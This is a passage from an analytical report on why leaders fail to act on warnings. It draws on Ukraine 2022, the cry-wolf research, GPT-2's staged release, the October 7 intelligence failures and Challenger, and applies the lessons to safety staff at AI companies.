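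After about a month of briefings, the United States and the sceptical allies still disagreed about the intelligence, but they agreed to start planning in case it was right. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered to take diplomacy seriously if the allies would take planning seriously. The agreement made sense because planning takes few resources, so its action threshold is low. A government that put the chance of invasion at 10% could agree to it as readily as one that put it at 80%. An American team had already written playbooks for everything from a show of force to a full occupation, including refugee flows, cyberattacks and cuts in Russian gas. Britain sent anti-tank weapons, which proved important in the first weeks.

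Whether the response was enough depends on what anyone could have done. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, by someone involved in the run-up to the invasion, argues that the policy response never matched the clarity or urgency of the warning. That is a harsher verdict than Ikani's or that of the Norwegian editors, who count the case as a success. None of the measures leaders took stopped Putin, and it is not obvious that stronger measures would have.

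The people who warned of the invasion were also wrong about how the war would go. American analysts thought that Kyiv could easily fall, and the secretary of Ukraine's security council remembers hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that questioning the Ukrainians' will to fight had been "a bad assessment" on his part. Western analysts had also overrated the Russian army.

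This second error probably affected the response. The Americans were right about *p*, the probability of harm. But if Ukraine was going to collapse in days, heavy weapons would achieve little. Their estimate of *e*, the share of the loss that acting would prevent, was therefore too low, and their threshold for sending weapons was too high. Some critics have argued that the arms should have come sooner and in larger amounts. So a warner can be right that a disaster is coming and still mislead people about whether it's worth resisting.

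Jones relies heavily on interviews that American officials gave after events had proved them right, which invites hindsight bias. But the leaked document and Budanov's prediction both predate the invasion, so the main warning was not invented later.

### When acting costs the leader more than the harm does

The threshold C / (e × L) counts everyone's costs and losses. Suppose instead that a leader bears a share *a* of the cost of acting and feels a share *b* of the loss. Acting then pays for her only if

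p × e × b × L > a × C, or p > (a / b) × C / (e × L).

Her private threshold is the general one multiplied by a / b. If she bears the full cost but feels only a fifth of the loss, a threshold of 5% becomes 25%. If the chance of harm is 10%, acting would prevent an expected loss of twice its cost, but the part of that loss she feels is less than half the cost. If she feels a twentieth of the loss, her threshold rises to 100%, and no warning can make acting worthwhile for her.

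The share she feels includes money, blame, the risk of losing her job, and whatever she would feel about the people harmed. It shrinks if the harm will probably come after she has left or will mostly fall on strangers. A written warning may increase it, because she can't later claim that nobody told her. The ratio can also go the other way. The officials who closed Europe's airspace in 2010 would have taken much of the blame for a crash, while airlines and passengers paid for the cancelled flights, so the officials' private threshold for acting may have been far too low.

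A leader in this position can believe the warning completely and still do nothing. But she also has a motive to find it unconvincing, so people who see only her inaction can't easily tell whether incentives or honest doubt caused it.

Healy and Malhotra (2009) measured one such incentive in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* by comparing federal disaster spending with the vote for the incumbent president's party across US counties in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and planning for hurricanes. They analyzed changes within each county, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

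Voters rewarded the incumbent party for relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for that party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Neither preparedness spending nor the damage itself had a detectable effect on votes, though damage may have had some effect when a disaster struck shortly before the election. A president therefore lost few votes over a disaster and gained some by sending money afterwards, which left little electoral reason to spend on prevention.

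Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election.

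The standard error on the $7.37 estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13, which still favours preparedness, but only slightly at the low end. The estimate is also an average, so if governments fund the most urgent projects first, an additional dollar will do less than the estimate suggests. The voting results are correlations, though the difference between relief and preparedness is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

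It is less clear why voters behave this way. The delay before preparedness brings benefits doesn't seem to explain it, because voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Among types of relief, they rewarded only direct payments and ignored help that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money takes the form of direct payments, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if it did. Voters may also not know what preparedness achieves. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which opposition to such spending came from missing information or misconceptions about its advantages, not from a lack of experience with disasters. If that's right, a leader could strengthen her own incentive to prepare by explaining what the money buys.

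These numbers don't apply to companies, because executives don't answer to voters, but the incentives may be similar. An executive who delays an AI model to fix a hazard has to deal with lost sales and disappointed colleagues, while most of the harm from the hazard might fall on people outside the company. If the delay prevents an accident, nobody can show that it did.

### Specific evidence or persuasion

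Scholars disagree about what makes leaders take a warning seriously. Dahl, who favors tactical warning, argues that leaders tend to ignore general warnings and that even a precise one works only if the leader is receptive. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers could tell Admiral Chester Nimitz where the Japanese would attack and roughly when, and he had his carriers waiting for them. Before Pearl Harbor, nobody had been able to give his predecessor such a specific warning.

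*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which depends on the source, the message and the audience. On this account, precision is only one of several things that help a warning succeed. A leader may be persuaded by a general warning if it comes from someone she trusts and concerns something she already cares about, yet she may dismiss a precise one if she thinks the sender has an ulterior motive.

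The two accounts overlap, because Dahl's receptive leader is much like a well-disposed audience. They differ on whether a good source can make up for a vague message. Dahl's account implies that this is rare. The Norwegian warning about foreign acquisitions suggests that it does happen, since that warning was general and early but still led to a new law.

Some of the evidence from Ukraine supports each side. Zelensky and his foreign minister asked for details and did not get them, and French military intelligence was convinced only on the evening before the invasion, after allies sent it new intelligence. Dahl would predict this. But at Haines's briefing in November, every ambassador heard the same presentation, and those from Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with it while the French and Germans did not. The precision of the message can't explain that disagreement. However, the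 agreement of some ambassadors doesn't show that Haines persuaded them, because Britain had its own intelligence and the Baltic governments already expected the worst of Russia.

Separating the accounts would take a more controlled comparison. Researchers could give officials or executives written warnings about the same hazard, randomly varying the level of detail and the apparent sender, and then ask them to divide a real budget. If Dahl is right, detail should make a large difference and the sender a small one, and vague warnings should do badly whoever sends them. If Meyer and colleagues are right, many vague warnings should do well when they come from a trusted sender. The researchers would have to state the same probability of harm in every version. Outside experiments, precise warnings usually come late, when the harm is more likely, so leaders may be responding to the higher probability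 and not to the detail.

The accounts also differ in their predictions about how executives will respond to a foresight finding about a new AI hazard, such as the one from the employee in the earlier example who worries about voter manipulation. Her finding can hardly be precise about when or how the harm would occur. If Dahl is right, executives will at most pay for more research, and will wait for a failed test or an incident before they do anything expensive. The employee would do better to build an experiment that measures how far the model can shift people's opinions than to write a longer memo.

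On the persuasion account, she might succeed without the experiment, depending on who she is and what she asks for. An employee who had supported most past launches would probably get a better hearing than a known pessimist, for the same reason that ministers known as Russia hawks got a poor one before the annexation of Crimea. Asking for something the executive could readily agree to, such as limits on one feature, would also help. This account is more hopeful, because the company could act before the hazard appeared. But a well-liked employee with a mistaken warning would have the same advantages, so a company that relies on persuasion will sometimes act on the wrong warnings.

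Neither approach does much to change incentives. An executive who is privately willing to accept up to a 25% chance of harm could hear from someone she trusts that the chance is 10%, agree with the estimate, and release the model anyway.

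## False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Executives who trust the person warning them may still do nothing if that person's last few warnings were false alarms. The *cry-wolf effect* is a drop in people's response to warnings caused by earlier false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who lied about a wolf so often that nobody came when there was one. Unlike the boy, most people who raise false alarms believe that harm may be coming, and sometimes they are right to believe it even though the harm never arrives.

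People also stop responding when they get more warnings than they can handle, or when they have correctly learned that a source is unreliable. To an observer, both can look just like the cry-wolf effect.

### Too many warnings at once

Overload can happen even if every warning is true, so the remedy is to send fewer warnings at a time rather than to make each one more accurate.

Medicine has good data on this, because electronic records show which alerts doctors dismiss. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied more than 1.2 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, which 112 clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when a larger share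 were repeats about the same patient. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that clinicians did not become less responsive to them over time, which suggests that they were not simply getting used to the alerts.

That points to overload, though six reminders aren't many, and repeats, like false alarms, are often uninformative. Hospital monitors have both problems, since their alarms are frequent and often false. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly bad effects. Some nurses had deliberately switched the alarms off.

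### How much trust a false alarm should cost

Suppose a leader starts getting warnings from a new source. If the source is discerning, 50% of its warnings are true, and if it is alarmist, 10% are. She thinks these equally likely, so the chance that the first warning is true is 30%, the average of the two rates.

If the warning turns out to be false, she should trust the source less. A discerning source is wrong half the time and an alarmist one nine times in ten, so a false alarm is more typical of an alarmist. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the source is discerning falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 36%. The chance that the next warning is true is then 0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 10%, or about 24%. Each further false alarm lowers that chance by a smaller amount.

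| False alarms so far | Chance that the source is discerning | Chance that the next warning is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |

The last column can never fall below 10%, because even an alarmist is right 10% of the time. A leader with an action threshold of 5% should therefore keep acting however many false alarms she sees. But a leader with a private threshold of 25% will stop after one, even if she has updated her beliefs perfectly. So when people stop responding after a false alarm, we can't conclude that they have lost too much trust in the source. They have lost too much only if their trust falls further than it does in the table, for instance because they decide after one false alarm that the source must be an alarmist.

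True warnings have much more effect than false ones in this example. If the first warning had been true, the chance of the next one being true would have jumped to 43%, and it would take about three false alarms to undo that increase.

### Experiments on false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known laboratory work on false alarms, collected in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his basic experiment, he told volunteers they were about to get an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They were less afraid the second time. Later experiments added tasks and ways for the volunteers to protect themselves. But fear only roughly predicts what people will do, and a false alarm doesn't always leave them calm. UC Irvine (2019) reported that many people stayed anxious for days after learning that Hawaii's 2018 missile alert was false.

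In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to salt the roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer recommended salting when that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results for 354 participants.

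The computer gave more false alarms when it was more cautious, with rates of 68%, 64%, 60% and 53% from the most to the least cautious setting. Students trusted it more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they did not always follow its advice more. Compliance was highest in the two middle groups and lowest in the group with the fewest false alarms, probably because that group's computer missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The computer set to 20% missed only two. Raising the setting from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

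Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. With the computer set to 20%, students who saw the probability followed the advice more often than those who saw only the advice. Their decisions had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for the advice-only group and $920 for perfect decisions. But the experiment tested only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, so it can't show what happens when a source goes from usually right to almost always wrong.

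Stating a probability can also make people less likely to act. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with a similar task, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23% and salting was only just worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. This is a problem for anyone warning of a rare disaster, because the probability will usually sound low even when it is well above the level that justifies precautions.

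### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if the cry-wolf effect is large, it should show up there. Tornadoes are also convenient to study because heeding a warning doesn't affect whether a tornado forms, so a false alarm can't be mistaken for a disaster that the warning prevented.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more in areas where the rate was one standard deviation higher. They counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone took shelter.

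For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households within about a month of 17 weather events, most of them real tornadoes, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimated that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

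Yet the same people seemed not to notice the false alarms. Almost two thirds rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of the counties had false alarm rates above 50%. These ratings were unrelated to the actual rate and did not predict what people did. Perhaps they had learned from experience without being able to report it, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some way that the survey missed. Only 11% of the households called took part, which is another reason for caution.

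Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no cry-wolf effect. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether respondents had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. On average, respondents put the rate at 39%, but in their counties it was nearly 90%. They mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so the rates varied less than a good test would need. Respondents' accounts of their past behaviour may also be unreliable.

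Lim and colleagues report that in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and with it their intention to respond to future tornadoes. Issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms could therefore also lower trust, because more tornadoes might be missed.

These studies make a modest cry-wolf effect likely, but they don't show it reliably or explain how it works. Forecasters have acted on it anyway and started aiming for fewer false alarms, even at the risk of missing storms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter's results give little support for this change. They found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties, and concluded that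 the service could not save lives by accepting shorter warning times in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

Explaining a false alarm may be a better option. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond as well to the next warning, although a high rate of false alarms can weaken their response over time. Inaction blamed on false alarms can also have other causes. In PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?*, Somalis who had not followed flood warnings in 2023 said they lacked money, feared leaving their settlements, distrusted the source, or thought that forecasting rain interfered with God's will.

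### Israel's alert of May 1973

The Yom Kippur War is the standard historical example of the cry-wolf effect. In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would soon attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness anyway, which cost millions of dollars. No attack came. Egypt did attack in October, and Israel called up its reserves too late.

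The false alarm in May mainly helped the reputation of Zeira, who had doubted that war was coming. Elazar had apparently been wrong and Zeira right, so when Zeira said in October that war was still unlikely, people had more reason to believe him. The expense of the May alert must also have made Israeli leaders somewhat reluctant to order another.

But the cry-wolf effect requires leaders to have received a warning, and for most of the crisis Israeli intelligence was reassuring them instead. Zeira based his view on an assumption that did not come from the May alert. Copple explains that Israeli intelligence believed Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. Egypt's annual exercises also offered an innocent explanation for the troops at the canal.

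Israel's leaders also did more than the cry-wolf account suggests. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) reports that Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front line. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts that at 3:50 the next morning, Prime Minister Golda Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. The source, Ashraf Marwan, put the chance at 99%. By most accounts Marwan had also warned of an attack that spring, but the government still took him seriously and called up reserves within hours.

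The alert in May probably made Israel slower to mobilise, but it was not the main cause of the surprise. Without it, Zeira would still have thought war unlikely, and Elazar would still have had trouble getting the government to mobilise against Zeira's advice. Historians also disagree about whether the May alert was a false alarm. Some think President Sadat of Egypt meant to attack then but put it off. If Israel's preparations contributed to the delay, the alert helped to postpone an attack but was not credited with doing so.

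### The prevention paradox

A warning can look false when people heed it and prevent the harm. People often call this the *prevention paradox*, though epidemiologists use that name for the fact that a measure can greatly benefit a population while doing little for each person in it.

The paradox changes what a leader should learn from a quiet outcome. Suppose the leader in the earlier example acts on every warning, and acting always prevents the harm without leaving a trace. Nothing will happen whether the source is discerning or alarmist, so she can't tell from the quiet which it is. She should still give the next warning a 30% chance of being true. If she mistakenly counts each quiet outcome as a false alarm, her estimate will fall to 16% after three warnings, even if all three were true. To judge the source, she needs other evidence, such as an enemy's captured plans or what happened to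 people who ignored the same warning.

The Year 2000 computer problem is a contested example of a false alarm. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that these programs would confuse 2000 with 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been hype.

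The critics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less for Y2K, also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that some of these countries depended less on old software, and that they benefited from fixes that suppliers had made for everyone. Engineers had also found real faults in testing, and a few that they missed did damage. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These faults don't show that every repair was worth its cost, though, and the smooth start to the year in less prepared countries suggests that many were not. The warning could easily have been true for banks and hospitals and greatly exaggerated for office equipment.

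### GPT-2

In AI, the false alarm that sceptics mention most often concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, which was impressive at the time. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. Headlines soon said that OpenAI thought the model too dangerous to release.

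OpenAI had claimed less than that. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted to give people time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August, and two computer scientists published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

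The prevention paradox is a weak defence here. After November anyone could use the full model, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed, so the delay can't have prevented one. GPT-2 itself was evidently not very dangerous. Still, holding back a research model for nine months did little harm, so even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. OpenAI was also right about the kind of harm, though early. In 2024 it reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China and Iran had used its later models to write posts, although this had not helped them reach many more people.

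In 2019, some critics thought OpenAI's warning was a publicity stunt. That is more damaging than a charge of being wrong, because it likens the company to the boy in the fable, who knew his alarms were false. Ordinary people draw the same distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, 35% described one that had no good basis, and a few mentioned lies.

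It is hard to say how much the GPT-2 warning has affected later decisions, because people who bring it up may have had other reasons to doubt the new warning. But a false alarm can also reduce trust in people who had no part in raising it. People may doubt a safety employee who joined an AI company last year because of GPT-2, much as they doubted American officials' warnings about Ukraine because of Iraq.

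### Why a track record takes so long

Tornado forecasters find out within the hour whether they were right, and they issue enough warnings to build a record quickly. Safety staff who warn of rare hazards can't do this. Suppose an employee warns of ten unrelated hazards and correctly estimates that each has a 5% chance of causing serious harm within a year. There is about a 60% chance that none of them will cause serious harm in that time. If none does, she will look like an alarmist even though her estimates were correct.

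An executive would also struggle to check her estimates against outcomes. If the executive suspects that the true figure is 1% rather than 5%, each uneventful outcome favours 1% by only 99 to 95. Starting from even odds, it would take 56 uneventful outcomes in a row to make 1% ten times as likely as 5%. At four warnings a year, that is 14 years, which is longer than OpenAI has existed. The models would also have changed so much by then that her early record might be a poor guide to her current judgment. And if the company acts on her warnings, the prevention paradox makes the outcomes hard to interpret.

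A safety employee can build a track record faster by also making predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as how well the next model will do on a test of hacking skill, or how long outside testers will need to get past a safeguard. This would show whether she understands the models, but someone good at predicting test scores may still be bad at predicting disasters.

She should also state a probability, so that nobody later mistakes "this might happen" for "this will happen". But people may take the number alone as permission to go ahead, as LeClerc's students did with a 20% chance of ice. The students made the best decisions when they saw both the probability and a recommendation, and the recommendation helped most when the probability was low. So along with her 5%, she should say what she wants the company to do and why 5% is high enough to justify it.

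## Bureaucratic politics and the filtering of warnings

A safety employee's warning may never reach anyone who can act on it, even if it states a probability and a recommendation. In a large company, it usually passes through several managers first. Each has a budget to protect and deadlines to meet, and can stop the warning or tone it down.

### Why units resist warnings

Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, two political scientists, gave the standard account of such behaviour in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972). They argued that a government's actions result from bargaining among officials who run units with different jobs and interests, so it is misleading to explain those actions as if one person had chosen them. Sometimes none of the officials wanted the result. Allison had developed the idea in a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Penn State World Campus' *Cuban Missile Crisis Essence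 of Decision discussion*, a set of teaching notes on that study, includes the claim that most organisations define their own health as growth in budget, manpower and territory.

A warning usually implies that a particular unit should spend its money or change its plans. Suppose a manager hears of a hazard in a project she runs. If she passes the warning on, she may lose her launch date or have to admit that she approved something unsafe. If she holds it back, usually nothing happens and nobody finds out. The theory therefore implies that she will want more evidence before passing the warning on than her boss would want before acting on it. She can delay or weaken the warning without lying, by asking for another round of tests, moving it to an appendix, or changing "likely" to "possible".

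Units are also likely to exaggerate warnings that help them. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than the Army or Navy did.

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that this kind of theory excuses leaders too easily, since they appoint the people who run the units and can overrule them. His objection is also fair when applied to warnings, because an executive who punishes bad news is partly responsible for not hearing it.

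### What a chain of managers can lose

Suppose a warning has to go through four managers, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. None of them looks obstructive, but the warning has only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the top. If one of the four always passed warnings on, the chance would rise to 51%. Removing two managers instead would raise it to 64%.

Softening adds up in the same way. If an employee reports a 10% chance of harm and each of four managers in turn lowers the figure by a fifth, the executive hears about 4%. If her threshold for acting is 5%, she will do nothing, which is the right decision based on the figure she received.

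The calculation assumes that the managers decide independently of one another and that each manager's decision can vary each time. If so, persistence helps, and an employee who sends three separate warnings has a 79% chance of getting at least one through. But if a manager blocks a warning because of a firm belief, she will block the second and third as well.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

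Hamas killed about 1,200 people when it attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained an early version of the attack plan in 2018 and a detailed version, known as "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. Several people then warned that Hamas was preparing to carry it out.

The lowest-ranking people to give warnings were the border observers, mostly young women conscripts who watched Gaza through cameras and sensors. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) collects their accounts from press reports. The observers described seeing people in civilian clothes approach the fence with maps and dig holes, once or twice a week at first, then daily. On one occasion, superiors told them that these people were farmers, and a senior commander threatened to court-martial an observer if she kept talking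 about "nonsense". Israel National News, relaying Army Radio's account of a military inquiry, reported that the warnings did reach the Gaza Division's command, including its intelligence officer, but that the division did not interpret them as evidence of preparations for an attack.

Warnings also came from Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. About three months before the attack, an experienced analyst there warned that a daylong Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, and a colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed her warning. A noncommissioned officer known in the press as V. later wrote to senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* calls her W. and reports that the division's intelligence officer told her the scenario was "completely imaginary".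 When she tried again in late September, he put off the discussion until after the holiday of Sukkot, and Hamas attacked the day after the holiday ended.

Ynetnews' *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that V.'s emails reached the division and Southern Command, the regional headquarters above it. Accounts differ on whether her concern went higher. Another noncommissioned officer says he mentioned it to Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, when Haliva visited the unit days before the attack. Haliva and two other senior intelligence officers say her document never reached them, and a written summary of the visit does not mention her scenario. A senior officer in the division also argues that V. showed the training was serious but did not warn of war. What she wrote still counts as a warning as this report uses the term.

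Some senior officials knew of the plan and others did not. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that it came to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention in 2018, but that Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned of it only after the attack. Some senior officers who studied the 2022 version did not know that the core of the plan was four years old. The head of the Operations Division was never briefed on the plan, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

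One warner bypassed this chain of managers, but nobody seems to have acted on his warning either. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small "Devil's Advocate" unit to challenge accepted views, and its assessments went directly to top officials. Hanauer and Connell recount that the head of the unit warned in writing on 21 and 26 September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and presented his case to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. His warning was less specific than V.'s, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that V.'s emails might have failed even if Haliva had read them.

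The most likely reason is that nearly everyone above the junior ranks believed Hamas wanted calm and economic growth in Gaza and couldn't mount a large ground attack. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up other teams to question this belief, but they mostly ended up agreeing with it. This only partly fits Allison and Halperin's theory. Units did have something to lose, because the army had moved troops and intelligence resources away from Gaza and would have had to move some back if it took the warnings seriously. Since the attack, Unit 8200 and the analysis division have blamed each other, as the theory would predict. But there is little public evidence that officers tried to protect their units by stopping a warning they believed.

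Some of the surviving observers think officers ignored them because they were women. Hanauer and Connell find this plausible, and add that the job had very low status. The observers were low-ranking women delivering an unwelcome message, so it is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

Official inquiries have not settled these questions. A committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. Its main findings, reported by Israel National News in November 2025, were that the army had enough good information to raise an alert and that nobody had properly investigated the handling of Jericho Wall. According to Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity*, the public has seen little of the committee's work, and the committee delivered its conclusions on individual responsibility orally. A second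 panel, under Roni Numa, is examining Jericho Wall, but only within the military. In July 2026 Israel National News quoted Numa as saying that his panel was still investigating and only "beginning to understand" what happened. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that no state commission had begun to examine the political leadership by the third anniversary of the attack.

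*Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes testimony from people in the army who say they are still afraid to raise warnings. The October Council, a group of victims' families, gathered the testimony. The council is campaigning on the issue and much of the testimony is anonymous, so it doesn't show how common the fear is.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

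The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986 is a closer parallel to a product launch, because the people who received the warning had a schedule to keep. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and cold made the rubber slow to seal. The evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far.

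NASA managers challenged this in a teleconference. The engineers' evidence was suggestive but patchy, and one of the worst earlier leaks had happened in warm weather. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. Four managers then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. The NASA managers on the call did not tell their superiors, who made the final decision, that the engineers had objected. An O-ring failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

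In a normal review, engineers had to show that a flight was safe. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that before the Challenger launch they had to prove it was unsafe. This reversal decided the outcome. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe. Under the usual rule, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground, because the data were also too weak to show that the flight was safe.

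The usual rule was also the right one. If a day's delay would have removed the danger and been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, delaying was justified when the chance of disaster was above 0.1%. The engineers' evidence was easily strong enough to meet that threshold. It could have been stronger if they had included the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident plotted every earlier flight and found O-ring damage on all four of the coldest, compared with three of the other 20.

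The commission also criticised NASA for continuing to fly in the years before the launch despite repeated damage to the rings. Its report gave many people the impression that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study this supposed misconduct, but concluded in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

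Her explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When it did, on the second shuttle flight, engineers analysed the damage and judged there was enough margin to fly again. The next flights returned safely, so some damage became normal. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they now considered normal and accepted that too. Each decision followed the proper procedures. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, also stresses her finding that knowledge was scattered among groups that shared too little of it.

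The 24 safe shuttle missions before *Challenger* was lost were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of completing all 24 without one would have been about 38%.

Critics mainly object that Vaughan excuses the managers too easily. She shows that people followed procedures and widely believed the rings were safe, which is good evidence that the managers did not simply break the rules. But she also accepts that normalization can make misconduct easier in other organisations, and it is not obvious why *Challenger* should be an exception. Managers can sincerely think a risk is normal and still avoid closely examining evidence that would delay them. Her account has trouble explaining the teleconference, because the engineers did not regard that launch as normal and said so. It works better for the years before, when many of the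 same engineers had helped to approve flights with damaged rings.

An AI company could drift in the same way. If it releases a model with a slightly worse safety test result than the company would once have accepted, and nothing bad happens, that result may become the standard for the next model. A safety employee who objects to releasing the next model will then have to explain why it is different from the last one.

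### How ethics staff get heard in technology companies

Interviews with AI ethics staff show what this is like for the people giving warnings. The studies below are best read as history, since they all date from 2023 and their subjects mostly worried about things like fairness and privacy. Still, most of the people interviewed, like many safety staff today, could raise an issue but couldn't stop a product.

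For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about putting ethics into practice at technology companies. They found three main obstacles. Teams organised their work around product launches, so it was hard to make ethical problems a priority. Companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on in their work. People who raised issues often took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

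For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*, Wesley Deng and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies to learn how staff deal with such obstacles. Many attached fairness concerns to something the company already required, such as a privacy assessment, or turned them into metrics familiar to engineers. Others spent a lot of time translating between specialists. The practitioners worried that these tactics compromised the work. A fairness problem that fits neither a privacy assessment nor a metric may get no attention, which would be a particular difficulty for foresight findings.

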